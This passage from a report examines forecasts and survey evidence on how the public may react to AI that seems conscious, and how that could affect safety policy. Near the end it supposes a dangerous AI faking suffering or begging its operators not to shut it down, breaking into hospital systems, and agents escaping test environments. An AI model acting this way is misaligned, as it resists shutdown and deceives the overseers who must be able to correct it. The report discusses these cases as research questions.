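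6. **Publish a number, a range and a name.** The group might forecast 33%, with an 80% chance that the result will be between 24% and 45%. Someone should be responsible for explaining it and for updating it when new evidence arrives.
7. **Compare the costs of being wrong.** If officials delay a safety measure because they expect a backlash that never comes, people may be harmed in the meantime. If they act and the backlash does come, they may be able to adjust the measure. Which mistake is worse depends on the measure, and the forecast alone can't settle it.

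If the accident never happens, nobody can score the forecast. The group should therefore practise on more frequent events, such as a company retiring a popular model, a state law taking effect or a lab disclosing that an agent escaped its test environment. A year of such events could produce enough results to show whose forecasts deserve attention.

Existing forecasting projects could host some of this work. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which DellaVigna and Vivalt helped set up, collects predictions of research results before they are known, so it would suit the scenario experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, mostly about AI's future capabilities, uses and economic effects. They could also forecast the results of the next Quinnipiac or Navigator poll.

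## What has been forecast about the response to AI that seems conscious?

Many people may at some point become convinced that an AI system has feelings. Psychologists have studied this possible reaction for several years, although the AI that would cause it hasn't arrived yet. Allen's agenda gave it more space than any other public reaction, and researchers have since run experiments, repeated surveys and made numerical forecasts about it. It is therefore a good test of whether studying a reaction early is worthwhile.

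The research uses several overlapping terms. A conscious system has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. A sentient system can also have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Some researchers call any computer system with subjective experience a "digital mind."

### Three possible reactions

In February 2025, Caviola, who now leads the research initiative Cambridge Digital Minds, argued for studying public reactions to AI that seems conscious early. Scientists may never agree on whether an AI is conscious, so laws and customs will depend on what people believe. If people wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer, they may spend money on the systems' welfare or give dangerous systems more freedom. If they wrongly deny it, companies could cause suffering on an enormous scale without anyone objecting.

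Caviola describes three ways the public might react:

- Most people stay sceptical, perhaps for good. Humanity has been slow to extend moral concern to animals, and companies and their customers would save money by denying that AI can feel.
- Belief spreads gradually, mainly because people form emotional bonds with AI friends and partners.
- Society goes through a long period of disagreement, which could harden into a party dispute like the one over abortion.

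The reactions Caviola describes are a useful guide to what researchers should measure. But they cover almost everything that could happen, and Caviola doesn't say how likely each one is, so hardly any survey result could prove the forecast wrong. Caviola also warns that attitudes could shift quickly once people interact with more human-like systems.

### A colleague called Emma

Ladak and Caviola's *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments on how human an AI would have to seem before people believed it had feelings. The 3,455 participants imagined meeting AI systems far more advanced than today's.

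In the basic scenario, it is the year 2200 and the participant has an hour-long video call with a warm, friendly new colleague called Emma. Emma looks and behaves exactly like a human, but the participant then learns that Emma is an AI and that experts unanimously agree Emma has real feelings. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far Emma had feelings and other mental states, and did the same for an ant, a chimpanzee and a human. About 70% gave the ant a higher rating than Emma.

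The researchers then made the scenario more persuasive. In one version, the participant had worked with Emma for a year. In others, Emma was a digital copy of a human brain, had a lifelike robot body, or had a biological body with a chip in place of the brain. None of these changes raised Emma's average rating above the ant's.

In a study that Caviola describes, people who heard that experts considered an AI sentient rated its sentience only slightly higher than people who heard nothing about experts. An announcement by scientists might therefore change few minds at first, though the evidence is a single study.

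Ladak and Caviola also asked whether AI could ever have feelings. About 25% of respondents thought it possible, 44% thought it impossible and 31% were unsure. Caviola cites a similar survey from 2023 in which more people thought AI sentience possible (38%) than impossible (24%), and 38% were unsure.

Participants may have struggled to imagine Emma, and so underestimated how much such a colleague would affect them, because reading that you have known someone for a year is very different from knowing them that long.

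Allen and Caviola's experiment with a real chatbot gives some support to the sceptical result. Participants' average rating of the chatbot's capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100, and they mostly thought it was pretending. But the conversations were short, and the participants had no prior attachment to the chatbot.

### How many people think AI is conscious?

Forecasts depend heavily on the question asked. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and more than 800 American adults on how likely AI with subjective experience was to exist by certain dates.

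| Date | Public (median) | AI researchers (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The typical American in this survey put the chance of conscious AI existing by 2100 at 60%. Yet most people who read about Emma, in a scenario set a century later with every expert convinced, thought an ant had more feelings. The samples were different, but the difference in questions probably explains more of the gap, since people can accept that conscious AI may exist one day and still reject every example of it. Estimates in the survey also varied widely, with a quarter of the public putting the chance at 95% or more and another quarter putting it below 24%.

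Surveys about existing chatbots are just as easy to misread. In a 2024 study, about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a rating above zero for consciousness, but the median rating was 16 out of 100. Participants who gave such low ratings could easily have meant "I can't rule it out". Based on this study, the psychologist Clara Colombatto said in a University of Waterloo press release that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

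*AI and Consciousness* (2026), by a Google DeepMind researcher, cites the same study as evidence that the public is increasingly ready to see AI as conscious, but one survey can't show an increase. The best repeated measure is in the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), which describes five national surveys of American adults. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 18% thought some current AI was sentient, compared with 17% of 1,344 respondents in November 2026.

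All these studies rely on what people say about their own beliefs. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still have a different attitude that a survey doesn't detect. Stable survey answers therefore don't prove that people still treat chatbots as they did in 2021.

### What experts forecast in 2025

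For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) collected forecasts from 67 people in February and March 2025. The group included digital minds researchers, AI and policy specialists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and seven professional forecasters. About 50 of them answered the questions on public reactions.

These participants had to assume that the first digital mind is created by 2040 and is a machine learning system, then forecast public opinion ten years after its creation. The median forecasts were that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist, 50% would want to give them basic protection from harm, and 30% would want to give them civil rights such as owning themselves. Only one in ten participants expected a majority to support civil rights for digital minds.

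The participants reasoned that digital minds could argue for themselves in human language, which animals can't do, and that people who love an AI companion might campaign for its rights. But they also said that rights would be expensive for anyone who relied on AI labour. Most participants expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or benefit.

The forecasters disagreed most about politics. Their median estimate was a 37.5% chance that digital minds' rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in the United States. But the middle half of the estimates spanned almost 59 percentage points, so the median is a poor guide to any one forecaster's view.

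The forecasts have two larger problems. First, Caviola and Saad acknowledge that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, and these people may also expect the public to come to agree with them. Second, social scientists have a mediocre record of forecasting social trends, even ones that are much easier to measure.

It may also never be possible to score these forecasts, because they concern public opinion ten years after the first digital mind, and people might not know when that period had started. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, both the public and AI researchers put the chance that humans could recognise a conscious AI at only about 60%. A better question would be whether at least 25% of Americans in the Sentience Institute's next survey will say that some current AI is sentient, because that can be settled without knowing whether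 any AI is conscious.

### How the forecasts compare with 2026

*Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports more results from the November survey. The table lists the expert forecasts next to the most similar questions.

| Subject | Median forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Closest result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 60% believe digital minds exist | 17% think some current AI is sentient (Sentience Institute) |
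| Protection | 50% want basic protection from harm | 51% support welfare standards for sentient AI (Sentience Institute) |
| Rights | 30% want civil rights | 31% support legal rights (Gault) |

The close match in the last two rows suggests that the experts expected a huge rise in belief but hardly any rise in support for protection or rights. They may have started from existing polls. In May 2024, 36% of the public supported some civil and political rights for AI with subjective experience. The match doesn't mean that the forecasts have come true, because they describe a world that already contains digital minds.

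Support for protecting AI has been falling. The share of Americans who said sentient AI deserves respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2026, and support for welfare standards fell from 59% to 51%. Over the same period, the share who expected sentient AI to be harmful rose from 69% to 82%. Chance would rarely produce a change of more than four points in samples of this size.

According to the Sentience Institute, more people saw AI as having emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the figure was back at its 2021 level, even though AI use had grown enormously. A forecast that simply extended the rise from 2021 to 2023 would have been wrong.

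Lasting scepticism fits these results best of Caviola's three reactions, but it doesn't capture how hostile people have become. In the 2026 survey, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Caviola suggested that fear of losing control, or of humans no longer being special, could make people refuse to accept that AI has feelings. This was a sensible guess about the cause, but Caviola didn't estimate how strong the effect would be. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the survey's researchers, told Gault that the reaction had been "a lot worse than people in AI expected".

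Anthis still expects a growing divide between people who care for AI and people who flatly oppose it. National averages can't rule this out, because a small group could be getting much more attached to its AI companions while everyone else becomes more hostile.

Polls also differ on public support for banning such systems, which is another reason for caution. In 2026, 69% of Americans supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Two and a half years earlier, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that only 31% of respondents wanted governments to ban AI with subjective experience, while 41% opposed a ban. Support may have grown between the surveys. But "sentience in robots" may also sound more alarming than "subjective experience", and 28% of the earlier respondents were neutral or said they didn't know.

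### Would people protect a dangerous AI?

Safety measures could become harder to carry out if people believe that an AI can suffer. They might see the AI as a victim and object to testers deliberately putting it in stressful or deceptive situations, to engineers altering its values, and to anyone having the power to shut it down. Caviola adds that a dangerous AI might pretend to suffer to gain more freedom.

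No study described here has tested whether people would oppose a specific safety measure for this reason. The closest evidence is that Allen and Caviola's participants were reluctant to harm the chatbot. Many said that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. Few believed it could feel, so resistance may not require any belief in AI consciousness. The GPT-4o protests also showed that attached users will defend a model, but that model wasn't threatening anyone.

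Other survey results suggest that most people would side with humans over AI. When asked about an AI they were confident had subjective experience, 51% of Americans opposed letting it act freely and outside the control of others, while 33% were in favour. 59% thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience. Belief in AI consciousness could therefore increase support for a power to shut AI down among people who find conscious AI frightening.

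A third of the public is still a large minority, and a dangerous AI wouldn't need to persuade all of them. It might only need to convince the engineer on duty or a judge who could delay the shutdown.

A scenario experiment could test whether an AI's pleas reduce public support for shutting it down. All participants would read about an AI that had broken into a hospital's computers, and a random half would also read that it had begged its operators not to switch it off. If the plea lowered support for an immediate shutdown from 90% to 85%, officials could probably carry on as planned. If it lowered support to 60%, they would want clear rules in place before they needed them.

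### Would people laugh at the precautions?

The opposite danger is that people find the idea of AI feelings absurd and reject any precaution that mentions them, including one that would also protect humans. Caviola and Saad's participants noted that interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, could help detect both dangerous goals and signs of suffering. A legislator who dismissed research into AI feelings could therefore end up cutting funding for safety research too.

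Polls show little sign of this so far. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 85% of the public and 68% of AI researchers agreed that developers should introduce safeguards now against the possible harms and risks of AI with subjective experience. Government regulation now had the support of 66% of the public and 41% of researchers.

The safeguards question didn't say what the harms were, though, so some people may have wanted to protect humans from the AI and others to protect the AI from humans. Without a comparison group, the survey also can't show whether the idea of AI consciousness raises or lowers support for safeguards.

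Support was much weaker when the question was clearly about the AI's own welfare. 43% of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake, compared with more than 90% for animals. So a testing law might lose votes if it also required companies to check whether their models were suffering.

Experts disagree about whether protecting humans will conflict with protecting digital minds. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median answer was 4 on a scale from 1 (mostly conflict) to 7 (mostly mutual support). Much depends on the safety measure used. Giving an AI values close to ours would benefit both humans and the AI, because it would then need less forceful control. Constantly monitoring an AI and forcibly changing its memory might protect humans while harming the AI.

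One way to avoid the conflict is to delay creating digital minds. Of the 65 experts who judged a moratorium until 2040, eight thought it would be bad. Some warned of a public backlash, but the 69% support for a ban in 2026 makes that look less likely, at least until people learn what else a ban would stop. Companies could also avoid making systems seem more conscious than experts think they are, as Caviola recommends. Fewer users would then believe that a safety test was torture.

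If people end up deeply divided, governments may still agree on rules. People who will never agree on whether a model can suffer might still agree on who may switch it off, and when. Will, Mitch and colleagues, who write a newsletter on digital minds, describe a proposal by Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind for ongoing public deliberation.
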